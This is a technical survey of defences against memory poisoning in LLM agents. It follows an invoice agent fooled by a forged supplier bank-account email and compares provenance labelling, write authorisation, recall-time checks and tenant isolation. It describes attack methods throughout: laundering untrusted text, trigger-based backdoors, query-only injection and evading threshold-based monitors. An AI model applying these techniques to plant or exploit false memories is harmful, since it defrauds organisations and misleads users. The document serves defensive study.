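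These gains are measured against a basic agent under the same restrictions. Citing the original papers on CaMeL and FIDES, Kolluri and colleagues report that task completion on AgentDojo falls by up to 30% compared with an undefended agent. They argue that this comparison is unfair because, in practice, an organisation would make an undefended agent ask a person before each consequential action, and the benchmark scores ignore those interruptions. They therefore count how many actions need approval. On AgentDojo, even basic label tracking reduced that number by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion.

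Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, adds knowledge of the policies to FIDES so that the planner can avoid steps it predicts the harness will block. In February 2026 they reported that, without human help, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES, and that it cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark whose tasks never require the agent to choose its steps based on what it reads. The approval counts come from runs without attacks and assume that a person would approve each blocked step of a successful task. They measure how often people would be interrupted, but not how well people would judge a request during an attack.

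The argument for counting approvals seems right, because people will learn to click "yes" if an agent asks about everything. But the guarantees hold only if the labels and policies are correct. FIDES also depends on tool descriptions being trustworthy, so it would not stop the poisoned descriptions discussed in the previous section. An organisation still has to approve its sources before it labels them.

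### How untrusted content comes to look trusted

Ouyang and Hou checked all 97 user tasks in one version of AgentDojo and found none that carries memory into a later session. They also report that FIDES's labels last for only one run. If an agent saves a note from an email and the harness doesn't save the label with it, the note will look like the agent's own knowledge when the agent reads it a month later.

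Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering and identifies three ways it happens. The simplest is summarising, where the agent puts an outsider's claim into its own words and the new note no longer has a visible link to the email.

A trusted tool can also return the claim. Suppose the agent copies the new account number into a comment field in the wholesaler's accounts system. When it later looks up Marsh Timber, it gets the number from a system it has good reason to trust. A thief can also fake agreement to fool systems that count supporting evidence. The thief could send three emails from different addresses and put up a web page with the same account number, so that four items from one source look like independent confirmation.

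Inspecting the wording doesn't solve this, because a laundered note about a bank account reads like any other note about a bank account. Louck had three models score stored items for maliciousness and varied the score at which the system would block an action. Stopping every laundered attack required a setting that also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest setting tested that let all the legitimate actions through, 25.9% of the attacks succeeded.

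### MemLineage and its threshold

MemLineage tries to preserve the link through each rewrite. When the agent saves a note, the harness records which earlier items were in the model's context and gives each a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence on the note. The new note then takes the worst trust level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold, τ. In a simplified form of Ouyang and Hou's rule,

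trust(note) = max { trust(parent) : weight(parent) > τ },

where a higher number means less trustworthy. Before a sensitive tool runs, the harness checks the trust labels of the memories behind the call. It can deny the call, ask the user, or remove the untrusted passages and let the agent try again.

Setting the weights is the hard part. The coarsest method gives every item in the context a weight of 1. An untrusted label is then never lost at any threshold below 1, but it also spreads to notes that the untrusted item did not influence. A second model can instead estimate each parent's influence, which marks fewer harmless notes as untrusted but may underestimate the influence of a harmful parent.

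In one scripted sequence from Ouyang and Hou, the estimated weight starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% with each rewrite, giving about 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label remains through four rewrites and is lost at the fifth. With a threshold of 0.5, it is lost at the third. Raising the threshold therefore makes the system more permissive, though an administrator might expect it to make the system stricter.

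A note with no parent above the threshold counts as trusted. An attacker who can lower the untrusted parent's weight, perhaps by planting text that misleads the second model, can therefore get past the check. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, an untrusted parent had a weight of 0.2, below the threshold of 0.3, and the harness allowed the sensitive action. An administrator can reverse the default so that the harness blocks sensitive actions based on notes with no recorded parent. Doing so closed one of the gaps but also blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which a user had directly stored an instruction to send an email.

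With the coarse weights, MemLineage stopped all three scripted attacks, including the two that signatures alone did not stop. The script fixed the attacker's moves in advance, so this result shows that the mechanism works as designed but gives little indication of how often it would fail in use. Tests with real models were small. In 20 trials with GPT-5.3-Codex, an undefended agent sent the attacker's email 25% of the time and the agent with MemLineage never did, but with so few trials the true rate for the agent with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

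### TMA-NM and what its model check covers

Louck's own design, TMA-NM, does not estimate influence. When the agent saves an item, a monitor outside the model labels it according to the authenticated channel it arrived on. An item from the user or a trusted tool can support a consequential action. An item the agent wrote itself can inform an answer, and an item from an untrusted source cannot support any consequential action. Anything derived from untrusted material stays untrusted, however the agent rewords it. If untrusted material goes into a trusted tool, the tool's output is untrusted too, so this rule covers the comment field in the accounts system.

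An untrusted value can still gain authority if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it, such as the wholesaler's supplier register and the bank. The user can instead approve the particular action with a single-use authorisation tied to the tool, the value and the amount, so that nobody can switch the account number after approval. Two sources count as independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and don't draw on the same data. In one test, two compromised sources with shared data got past a simple count of sources 67% of the time, while the independence check blocked them every time. Two compromised sources that were independent still succeeded 67% of the time.

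Louck checked the rules with TLA+, a language for describing how a system can move from one state to another. The model had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it required two confirming sources. The checker examined all 3,270 reachable states and found none in which an untrusted item caused a consequential action without confirmation or the user's authorisation. When the decision depended on an item's content or on a link that rewriting could break, the checker found that the system could store an untrusted item, paraphrase it and then act on it.

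This check is narrow. Another machine check supports extending the result to more slots and sessions, but the last step of that argument is done by hand. Louck also notes that the formal model allows an action only when the security property being checked holds. The action step is therefore safe by construction, and the useful finding is that no other step, such as paraphrasing, gets around it. The formal model assumes that the monitor labels origins correctly, so it doesn't test whether a real harness can work out which stored item supplied an account number. Louck lists this as an open problem when the AI model's reasoning is hidden.

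In tests with eight models from 2025 or earlier, direct attacks succeeded against an undefended agent 84% of the time and laundered ones 68% of the time. TMA-NM stopped every attack in 192 runs of the direct attack and 192 runs of each form of laundering. It allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources had confirmed, but asked the user about every legitimate action that relied on unconfirmed outside information.

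Rival defences failed in the same tests, but they were simple rules that Louck wrote in the style of published systems. The rule standing in for CaMeL and FIDES treats memory as clean, so it was bound to fail when memory was poisoned. Its failure shows a gap in single-session protection, but not how either system would perform if it stored its labels.

TMA-NM and MemLineage may also be more similar than the comparison suggests. For a summary to inherit the email's label, TMA-NM's monitor has to detect that the agent used the email when it wrote the summary. It is safest to assume that everything in the context influenced the summary, as MemLineage's coarsest method does. An organisation that does this avoids the problem of fading weights, but many more of its notes will be untrusted.

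### When labels restrict too much

Labels that can only become more restrictive will spread through a system. If an agent opens an email containing ten harmless tasks that each need a trusted context, a person has to approve ten actions. PRUDENTIA lets the user endorse the email once, and the harness then treats it as trusted. This saves nine interruptions but makes that one decision matter more. If an employee endorses Marsh Timber's email because the invoice looks familiar, the harness will also trust the new bank account in it.

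Labelling individual values instead of the whole context reduces the problem. Ouyang and Hou examined 13 legitimate actions that the agent had to take with trusted and untrusted material in the same prompt. A harness that blocked every action when the context contained untrusted material permitted none of them. One that checked the source of each value completed nine, in some cases by replacing an attacker's account number with the one on a trusted bill, and blocked all 13 of the attacker's values. To do the same, a company would need its bank, contact list and other connected systems to label their data reliably. In their related AgentDojo tests, the researchers used the benchmark's correct answers in place of such labels.

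Karunanidhi's study examines a different use of provenance, in which the memory system gives priority to trusted items when selecting what to show the model. Karunanidhi works for the company that makes Aegis, which makes the unfavourable results somewhat more credible. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answers in long chat histories. Adding 360 plainly worded false memories, 1.2% of the total, cut accuracy from 85% to 30%.

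Aegis ranks each memory by a weighted sum that includes its similarity to the question and its trust level. On the trust scale, an internal item scores 0.7 more than an untrusted one. Other things being equal, the internal item therefore ranks higher as long as the untrusted one's lead in similarity is less than

0.7 × (trust weight ÷ similarity weight).

With the product's default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, this margin is 0.175. The false memories copied the wording of the questions, which raised their similarity by 0.32, easily enough to overcome the margin. Accuracy was 31.7%, statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with no defence.

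Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544 and raised accuracy to 47.5%. But an untrusted item now lost 0.245 points, more than half of what similarity could contribute, and in practice it could never outrank the many internal items on the same subject. To measure how the penalty affected genuine evidence, Karunanidhi removed the false memories and marked that evidence as untrusted. Accuracy fell from 85.8% without the penalty to 4.2% with it, and the system did not retrieve the evidence for any question. It mostly declined to answer, which is better than inventing an answer.

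Marking all the evidence as untrusted is an extreme case, but by Karunanidhi's arithmetic, a system that got a tenth of its evidence from untrusted channels would still lose about a tenth of the questions it could otherwise answer. The wholesaler would probably lose far more, since nearly everything it knows about a supplier's invoices arrives by email. Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of retrieved items that can come from untrusted sources, which would limit an attacker without shutting out genuine emails, but has not built or tested this. The results come from only one memory system and one way of measuring similarity.

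For a business like the wholesaler's, it seems better to check provenance mainly when the agent acts. The agent can then read supplier emails freely, but the harness stops it from changing a bank account based on them. This does not protect an employee who only asks which account Marsh Timber uses. Louck found that untrusted memories still often biased answers under every defence tested, including TMA-NM, so the harness should at least show the employee that the account number came from an email.

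## Controlling what is written to memory and recalled from it

Origin labels limit what the agent can do with the note about Marsh Timber's bank account, but the note stays in memory and can still mislead an employee who asks about it. An organisation can also try to stop the agent from saving such a note or recalling it.

### From an email to a payment

The note passes through five stages, and a check can sit at any of them:

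| Stage | What happens to the note | Possible check | What the check cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent opens the supplier's email | Scan the email for hidden instructions | Whether the agent will save any of it |
| Extraction | The model condenses the email to "Marsh Timber has a new bank account" | Restrict what the agent may save from each source | Whether the email is genuine |
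| Storage | The harness saves the note | Compare it with existing notes, or hold it for approval | Which requests will bring it back |
| Recall | The harness adds the note to the prompt for a new payment | Check its expiry date and compare it with related notes | What the email said, unless the harness kept a link |
| Action | The model proposes a payment | Check where the account number came from, or ask a person | Whether the number is right |

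*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge et al., 2026) distinguishes four ways in which agents come to save something. A piece of text may include an instruction to remember it. The system prompt may contain a standing policy, such as to save anything important. Compaction may carry material from a long session into permanent storage. The agent may also turn a completed task into a skill, which a later section covers. The text itself dictates what the agent stores only in the first case. In the other three, the model chooses what to store, so an attacker can succeed with text that merely looks worth keeping.

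Extraction does not reliably remove such text. An attack can survive summarization if the summary keeps its meaning, as *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If the attack depends on an exact phrase, the attacker can disguise the phrase as a name. *MemPoison* (2026) uses this method because models tend to copy names word for word when they rewrite a passage.

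### Why the delay defeats a check on one session

The notation in *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, makes the problem clear. Let Mₜ be the contents of memory after session t, τₜ the record of what happened in that session, and xₜ the user's request. Then

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ) and cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where U is whatever the system does to update its memory, ρ is its method of recall, and cₜ is what it recalls for the request. Suppose the Marsh Timber email arrives in session 3 and someone pays the supplier in session 40. The email is part of τ₃, so it can affect M₃. The agent's recall in session 40 draws on M₃₉, which may still contain the note.

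Someone monitoring session 3 would find an email and an ordinary save, while session 40 would show a genuine request from an employee and an ordinary recall. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) observes that neither session contains evidence of both halves of the attack. To connect the halves, the harness has to keep a link from each note to the session that produced it.

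Researchers at the University of Calgary examined this delay in 2,614 simulated attacks, each lasting many steps, which one of them describes in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. The attacks included slow drift and backdoor triggers, in which a planted memory has no effect until a particular request arrives. Evaluations that judged each step separately could miss both, which became apparent only in later interactions. The article gives no detection rates, and the simulations do not show how often anyone attempts such attacks.

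The delay also makes repair harder. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromised email tool that returns a malicious message, which the agent then stores. Fixing the tool does not remove the stored message. In some attacks, later memory updates write the planted instruction again, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026).

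### The access an attacker needs

Early research assumed a powerful attacker, and *AgentPoison* (2024) required one who could write directly to the agent's memory or document collection. The attacker plants a few examples containing a trigger phrase, and the agent retrieves them when the same phrase appears in a request. The paper reports success rates of at least 80% with less than 0.1% of the collection poisoned. One version adds only the trigger phrase to a stored example in which a driving agent correctly stops the car, so that the agent may learn to associate the phrase with stopping. A reviewer would find this difficult to spot because every action in the example is still correct.

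*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that plants malicious records in an agent's memory. The attacker needs only an ordinary user's access, provided all users share one memory. In a medical example, the attacker asks about patient A and adds that A's data is now saved under patient B. The agent answers accordingly and stores the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question, gradually shortening the added claim, until the agent stores a normal-looking question about A with reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent recalls these records and may look up B instead. Across several agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the attack got 98.2% of the malicious records into memory and produced the intended reasoning 76.8% of the time.

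Those rates came from conditions that favoured the attack. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a health-record agent using GPT-4o-mini. With an empty memory, it succeeded about 62% of the time. With six legitimate memories already present, two of them about the targeted patient, it succeeded 6.67% of the time, because the agent was more likely to recall a correct example than a poisoned one. When the researchers let the agent recall ten memories instead of three, the success rate rose to 38%.

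Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard in a hospital with millions of records, but one pair of patients and six memories are too little evidence for that conclusion. The protection probably depends on correct records that closely resemble the question, and a new patient, or a new supplier at the wholesaler, would have few of them. Still, the result shows that a test on an empty memory can greatly overstate the risk to an established one.

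InjecMEM reduced the attack to one interaction. The attacker's message opens with a long passage of words associated with a topic, such as symptoms and treatments, which helps the memory system retrieve it for later questions on that topic. It ends with a short string that Tian and colleagues optimised to make the model give a chosen answer wherever the string appears in a long prompt. Finding this string required access to the model's internal calculations, and a string optimised only for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters failed completely on the 3 billion and 14 billion versions. The attack suits systems that store conversations verbatim, since a summary would probably destroy the string.

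Other attackers never communicate with the agent. In Lin and colleagues' eTAMP, the attacker alters a web page that the agent visits during normal work. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) puts the attack in a document that a user gives to the assistant. This attacker cannot read the memory, see the assistant's replies or take part in the later conversation. This case is closest to the wholesaler's position, since its employees open outsiders' documents every day.

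### Written, recalled and acted on

A planted memory does harm only if the agent stores it, recalls it for a later request and acts on it. A high rate at one stage can therefore give a misleading impression of the whole attack. InjecMEM's 76.6% is the share of cases in which the model gave the attacker's answer once the agent had recalled the poisoned record. It recalled the record for only 46.5% of questions on the topic. Together,

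0.465 × 0.766 ≈ 0.356,

so the attack succeeded for 35.6% of the questions. On a second memory system, MemGPT, the joint rate was 18.1%. Recall also declined with time. The agent recalled the record for 61.4% of first questions after the attack, but for an average of 35.4% over the first fifty. Tian and colleagues used small open models that were already old in 2026, so these figures illustrate how the stages combine better than they predict what a current product would do.

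Pulipaka and colleagues tested newer models with 700 pairs of documents and false memories. Some memories concerned preferences or beliefs, and others were meant to change how an agent used its tools. The rates below are for models that saved memories themselves and for later requests related to the planted memory.

| Model and aim of the false memory | Written | Recalled once written | Used once recalled |
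|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, conversation | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5, agent's actions | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, conversation | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, agent's actions | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

For memories aimed at an agent's actions, the combined rate across six models ranged from 3.0% to 66.0%. Judging by the separate rates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably had the lowest combined rate, and nearly all of its resistance came from refusing to save the memory. Once a false memory was in its context, the model acted on it in most of the relevant sessions. A wholesaler using that model would still be exposed if a false memory arrived by another route, such as an import from an older system.

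Requests on unrelated subjects were much safer, with combined rates of 5.0% or less. An attacker who wants to divert a payment needs a false memory that will be recalled when someone makes a payment, and the researchers' method rewords the memory to resemble likely requests.

The harness can matter as much as the model. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on their benchmark, MPBench, with both running the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Attacks wrote to memory 34.25% of the time on OpenClaw and 66.67% on Hermes. After a successful write, the planted memory influenced a later session 17.40% of the time on OpenClaw and 64.70% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each of the five kinds of attack that apply to both agents, then averaging the results, gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 44% for Hermes.

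Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to design. Hermes saves more readily and copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw consults memory only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes's approach helps an agent remember what it has learned, so an organisation that chooses the more cautious design may lose some of that benefit. In MPBench, the agents received some of the malicious text directly, labelled as external data, rather than through a tool call, so the rates in real use could differ.

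### Attacks on products in use

In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler describes MemoryTrap, a method of compromising Claude Code's memory. The attack reached persistent memory and other instructions that the agent trusted, and could then shape later sessions. One poisoned item could also spread to other users and to subagents, helper agents that take on part of a task. Cisco disclosed the method, and the flaw has since been fixed. Habler concludes that developers should separate trusted locations, such as the system prompt, from anything a user or outsider can alter.

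An attacker can also have a commercial motive. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described "AI Recommendation Poisoning", in which someone plants a lasting recommendation in an assistant's memory. Pulipaka and colleagues cite this as evidence that memory attacks are practical in realistic settings. In their own tests, memories meant for commercial manipulation were among the easiest to plant. A false note that the wholesaler prefers a certain timber merchant would be hard to notice, because it would lead to plausible advice and no obvious loss.

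Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks by hand in the ordinary web versions of assistants. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. The researchers had picked attacks that already worked in their main tests, so this is not an estimate of how often a new attack would succeed. It does show that the attacks can work outside the researchers' test set-up.

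### Deciding what the agent may save

Write authorisation means that the harness saves an item only if it can identify the source and a policy allows that source to add it. Lin and colleagues express the requirement as

for every m in Mₜ: src(m) ≠ ⊥ and auth(src(m), m, t_w(m)) = 1,

where m is a stored item, src(m) is its source, ⊥ means that no source is on record, and t_w(m) is the time of writing. The function auth returns 1 if the source is authentic and the policy permitted the write at that time. The agent's own statement that a note is approved does not count.

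The wholesaler could allow supplier emails to add delivery dates to memory but not bank details. When the agent tried to save the Marsh Timber note, the harness would identify the source as an outside email and the subject as a bank account, and refuse to save it. This rule is more precise than saving anything "important", a test that a thief's email can pass. The rule still depends on the harness classifying the subject correctly, and a delivery date from an approved source can be false.

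A simpler option is to tell the model not to save anything because a document tells it to. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a simple warning barely helped GPT-5.5, which still saved 94.6% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs. A warning refined by an automated search cut this to 1.2%, but attacks adapted to the new wording raised it to 15.2%. On Kimi-K2.6, the rate was 6.2% with the refined warning and 64.6% once the attacks were adapted. Combining the simple warning with markers around outside text worked better for both models, and adapted attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 3.0% on Kimi-K2.6. On DeepSeek V4-Pro, however, they succeeded 56.4% of the time, so an organisation would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models. Neither kind of warning stopped the assistants from saving memories when users directly asked them to.

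Detectors for prompt injection offer partial protection. Dash and colleagues tried four of them on memory attacks and on harmless text:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% |
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% |

PromptArmor caught 84.44% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as the phrase "remember for future sessions", but only 42.50% of those without them. Adapting it to memory attacks did not help. One attack without such signs is a network guide stating that staff must re-enter their passwords at a certain address to stay connected. The guide contains no command to save anything, and many genuine guides contain similar sentences.

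#### Risk scores and quarantine

A system can also give each proposed memory a risk or trust score. Sunil and colleagues combined checks for suspicious phrases, dangerous code and relevance to the question into a trust score, with a language model making some of the judgments. The harness saved only items that scored high enough. In a run with GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 proposed memories, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, including 54 that were malicious. Every accepted item had a perfect score of 1.0, so checking the same score again at recall would have removed none of them.

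Both models are old, and a newer judge may do better. But the failure in the second run would be easy to repeat, because the score reflected the model's confidence in an item and a well-worded attack made it confident. Anyone adopting a scoring system should test it on both genuine and malicious memories and report how often it rejects the former and accepts the latter, since a filter that rejects everything will appear perfectly secure.

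The harness can quarantine an uncertain item by saving it in a separate area that the agent cannot recall from, and release it only after a reviewer or an independent source confirms it. For the Marsh Timber note, the harness could create a task for the accounts team to phone the supplier. Lin and colleagues mention a stricter version, VerificAgent, in which people audit all proposed memories and then freeze the approved set. That may work for an agent with a narrow job, but an agent that learns something from every email would produce a long review queue, and its useful notes would be unavailable until they were approved.

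#### User confirmation

Asking the user is quicker than a formal review, but an attacker can exploit the answer. In one of Dash and colleagues' attacks, hidden text tells the agent to save a memory once the user gives a common affirmative reply. The user then says yes to something else, such as a draft summary, and the agent treats this as permission. The attack planted a false memory in OpenClaw 67.89% of the time and in Hermes 76.00%.

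It is safer for the harness to ask for confirmation outside the conversation. The harness shows the exact text of the proposed memory and where it came from, asks whether to save it, and accepts only an answer to that question. An employee who sees "Save a new bank account for Marsh Timber, taken from an email received today?" has a reason to pause. The harness should ask only about payments, permissions and similar matters, so that employees keep reading the questions.

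#### Contradictions and expiry

The harness can compare a proposed memory with those already stored. The *Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses* describes SSGM, another write check, which rejects changes that break consistency rules set in advance. At the wholesaler, such a rule could stop the agent from replacing a supplier's account number without approval. The check would catch the Marsh Timber note because an older number is on file, but it would miss a false number for a new supplier because there would be no earlier number to compare it with.

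A contradiction between two notes also doesn't show which one is wrong. Suppliers change banks, and an agent that always keeps the older account number will eventually pay a closed account. The harness needs to keep both notes with their dates and block payment until someone resolves the conflict.

An expiry date limits how long an unnoticed error can cause harm. Habler recommends expiry dates for agent memory, arguing that companies often mistake permanence for accuracy. The right period depends on the subject, because a promised delivery date is useless after the delivery but a supplier's legal name may remain correct for decades. Sunil and colleagues instead lowered the trust score of every memory as it aged. This would gradually weaken an old poisoned entry but also favour last week's fraudulent bank details over correct ones that someone verified two years ago.

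### Comparing memories at recall

Some problems become apparent only when the agent is about to use a memory. The harness then has the user's request, which was not available when the memory was written. A separate paper, also called *MemPoison* (2026), builds this difference into its tests. Its write-time checks receive the proposed memory, its context and its origin label, but no future requests. Its recall-time checks can change only the set of retrieved memories.

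A-MemGuard, a defence from 2025, compares related memories at this stage. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), it first retrieves several memories relevant to the request. It has the model reason from each one separately and measures how far each line of reasoning departs from the rest. It removes memories that lead to reasoning inconsistent with the rest, then records the failure as a "lesson" in a second memory, which the agent can consult before later, similar actions.

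Suppose the wholesaler's agent recalls five notes from past payments to Marsh Timber and the new note about the bank account. Five lines of reasoning lead to the old account and one to the new, so A-MemGuard would drop the new note. This prevents the fraud if a thief sent the email, but it discards the only correct note if Marsh Timber has moved banks.

The comparison also needs enough independent memories. When there is only one, *MemForm* (2026), which adapted A-MemGuard for its own benchmark, skips the comparison but does not mark the memory as safe. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few entries but fails when an attacker plants so many consistent forgeries that they become the majority.

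The *Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses* reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces the system's throughput by about 15%. These figures may be unreliable because the survey says A-MemGuard checks memories before saving them, while the other accounts say it checks them at recall. Even if the figures are right, they cannot apply to an attacker who controls most of the relevant memories.

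Another approach is to remove one recalled memory at a time and see whether the agent acts differently. This would reveal that the new account number depends on a single note from an email. But *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that testing K recalled memories requires repeating the task K times. An organisation could reserve this test for large payments, and would have to repeat the task without sending money.

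Attackers can exploit defences that learn from past attacks. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a system that writes new security rules after it observes a harmful episode. An attacker can stage a real attack so that the system learns a rule that keeps blocking legitimate work. The rule may still stop the original attack, so a test that measures only security will miss the problem. For example, if the wholesaler's agent learned from one fraudulent email to reject all emails about payments, it would block that fraud but could not process invoices. Like any other memory, learned rules therefore need approval, expiry dates and tests on harmless tasks.

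### Errors without an attacker

An agent can mislead itself with material from honest sources. An employee might say, "I think Marsh Timber usually bills in two instalments," and the agent might save "Marsh Timber bills in two instalments." In a later session, the agent will treat the guess as a fact. PASB tests for this by having a user make a claim in one session and questioning the agent in a new one. Lin and colleagues report that the stored notes sometimes expressed more confidence than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on them less, which suggests that the notes were part of the cause.

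The simplest remedy is to store the employee's words and the date alongside the summary. The harness can also label the claim as unverified and require the model to preserve phrases such as "I think". Checks for malicious text would not help, because the employee meant well and the claim may be true.

Stale facts cause similar trouble. The note about instalments may have been correct in March and wrong by October, after a new contract. It may still correctly answer a question about March, so deleting it isn't always appropriate. Lin and colleagues make the same point about an old policy, which can be relevant to an audit of past decisions but should not guide today's task. A memory therefore needs to be stored with the period for which it was true, and the harness has to compare that period with the one the request is about.

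Individually correct memories can also cause problems when combined. Lin and colleagues describe how an agent's behaviour in MemForm could change depending on which past experiences the system kept or the order in which it merged them. Each experience was valid on its own, so a person checking the memories one by one would find no error.

*MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, maintains memories according to how well past tasks turned out. A verifier assesses each task, and the system stores that judgment with the resulting memory, along with a record of the memory's use and links to conflicting memories. It then gives risky memories less weight and archives those that are stale or in conflict. MemGuard's success rate was 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points higher than that of ReasoningBank, the strongest earlier method tested, on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, and 2.4 to 3.5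 points higher on terminal and software tasks. Much of the gain came from keeping the judgments with the memories rather than from filtering the memories once.

These benefits give organisations a reason to maintain memory even if they doubt anyone will attack them. But the method relies on a verifier that can recognise a bad outcome. A payment to the wrong account goes through like any other payment, so the agent may record it as a success until Marsh Timber asks why its invoice is unpaid.

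## Keeping tenants, users and agents apart

A true, carefully reviewed note can still do harm if an agent recalls it for the wrong person. The wholesaler rents its invoice agent from a software company that also serves rival merchants. If a rival's employee asks what Marsh Timber charges and the answer contains the wholesaler's prices, a check for poisoning would find nothing, because no entry in memory is false.

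Lin and colleagues express the requirement as a rule about what a search may return. For every query q and every principal π,

R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)},

where M is the stored memory, R(q, π, M) is the set of entries the search returns, and scope(m) is the set of principals who may currently read entry m. The rule has to hold for any q, so clever wording should never bring back more. It applies between tenants, between employees of one tenant, and between agents that work for different teams.

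### How information crosses a boundary

In June 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, disclosed that a bug in its MCP server could have exposed one customer's data to other customers' users. Several ordinary design choices can cause this kind of failure.

The most direct route for a leak between tenants is a pooled index, which holds every tenant's entries in one collection and ranks them by how closely they match the query. Firms in the same trade write similar notes, so a rival's note about Marsh Timber may match the wholesaler's question better than the wholesaler's own notes do. Lin and colleagues report that MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues, traced leaks between users to pooled searches that returned another user's entries.

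A wrong or missing owner has the same effect. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a bug in a memory system where a user called Alice wrote that she was meeting Mallory at 3pm. A background step extracted this fact and saved it as a new entry, but left the owner field empty because no user was attached to that step. The system treated an empty owner as "system memory", so Alice's appointment was no longer private to her agent. The developers caught the bug before it exposed any outside user, and fixed it with one line that copies the owner from the original entry. But the system still uses an empty owner for material it shares on purpose, so another step that omits the owner could cause the same leak. It would be safer to give shared material an explicit label and reject any entry without an owner.

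To save time and money, a harness may cache its answers and reuse them when a new question means nearly the same thing. If the wholesaler's employee asks what Marsh Timber charges for oak and a rival's employee then asks the same question, the cache may return the wholesaler's answer without running a search, so a filter on the search has no effect. The harness has to tie each cached answer to the tenant and to the permissions of the person who first asked.

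Summaries are harder to control. The software company might have an agent summarise all its customers' notes about suppliers to improve its service. The company owns the summary, so a check on ownership would let every tenant read it, including a sentence that could only have come from the wholesaler. Lin and colleagues call for a separate check on each summary that covers all the entries used to write it.

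An agent can also pick up private material that nobody asked it to read. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test that plants personal facts in neutrally named files in the agent's working folder, such as a half-completed loan application saved as a "form". The test measures how often the agent opens these files, then checks whether the facts appear in the record sent to the memory writer, in the user's own memory, or in another user's. Which kinds of fact count as private depends on each user's survey answers, so an agent could not pass by following a single list of forbidden subjects.

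### Where to put the check

An organisation can give each tenant a separate store, filter by owner inside the search, or check the owner of each item that the search returns. As with the document indexes described earlier, checking last can leave too few results, and small tenants lose the most. Suppose the software company's index holds 1,000 entries, of which 100 belong to the wholesaler, and the agent requests ten results. If relevance is unrelated to tenant, the ten best matches will on average include

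10 × (100 ÷ 1,000) = 1

entry that the wholesaler may see. A check after ranking removes the other nine, and in about 35% of searches it leaves nothing at all. A filter inside the search ranks only the wholesaler's 100 entries, so it can return ten.

The software could instead fetch 100 candidates and discard the other tenants' entries. This would leave ten on average, though often fewer, and each search would pass about 90 of other firms' entries through the software. Late filtering often loses fewer results than in this example, because the wholesaler's questions tend to mention its own orders and suppliers. It could lose more if a much bigger rival buys from the same suppliers.

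In MemLeak's experiments with synthetic users, each of the three methods could block the leak, according to Lin and colleagues. The choice between them therefore depends more on what each one costs and how it tends to fail:

| Method | Results in the example | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate store for each tenant | Ten | More stores to run and update | The software opens the wrong store, or someone steals its password |
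| Filter inside the search | Ten | Every entry needs a correct owner | One query omits the filter |
| Ownership check on returned items | About one | Small tenants lose results | Logs or other software record the items before the check |

tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026) argues for the stronger kinds of separation. It warns that a badly configured index can return other tenants' entries before the filter runs, and that any logging software in between will see them. It recommends a separate index or partition for each tenant, or an access rule that the database itself enforces. This is a blog post, so it is better as an explanation of what can go wrong than as evidence of how often it does.

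Separate stores still need separate, well-protected passwords. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) tested a system with a separate database and credentials for each tenant. Attacks on the credentials compromised two tenant databases in 35 attempts. The test is too small, and too dependent on the passwords involved, to predict a rate elsewhere. But giving each tenant its own password limits the damage from one stolen password to that tenant's store, whereas a stolen password to a pooled index may expose every tenant's data.

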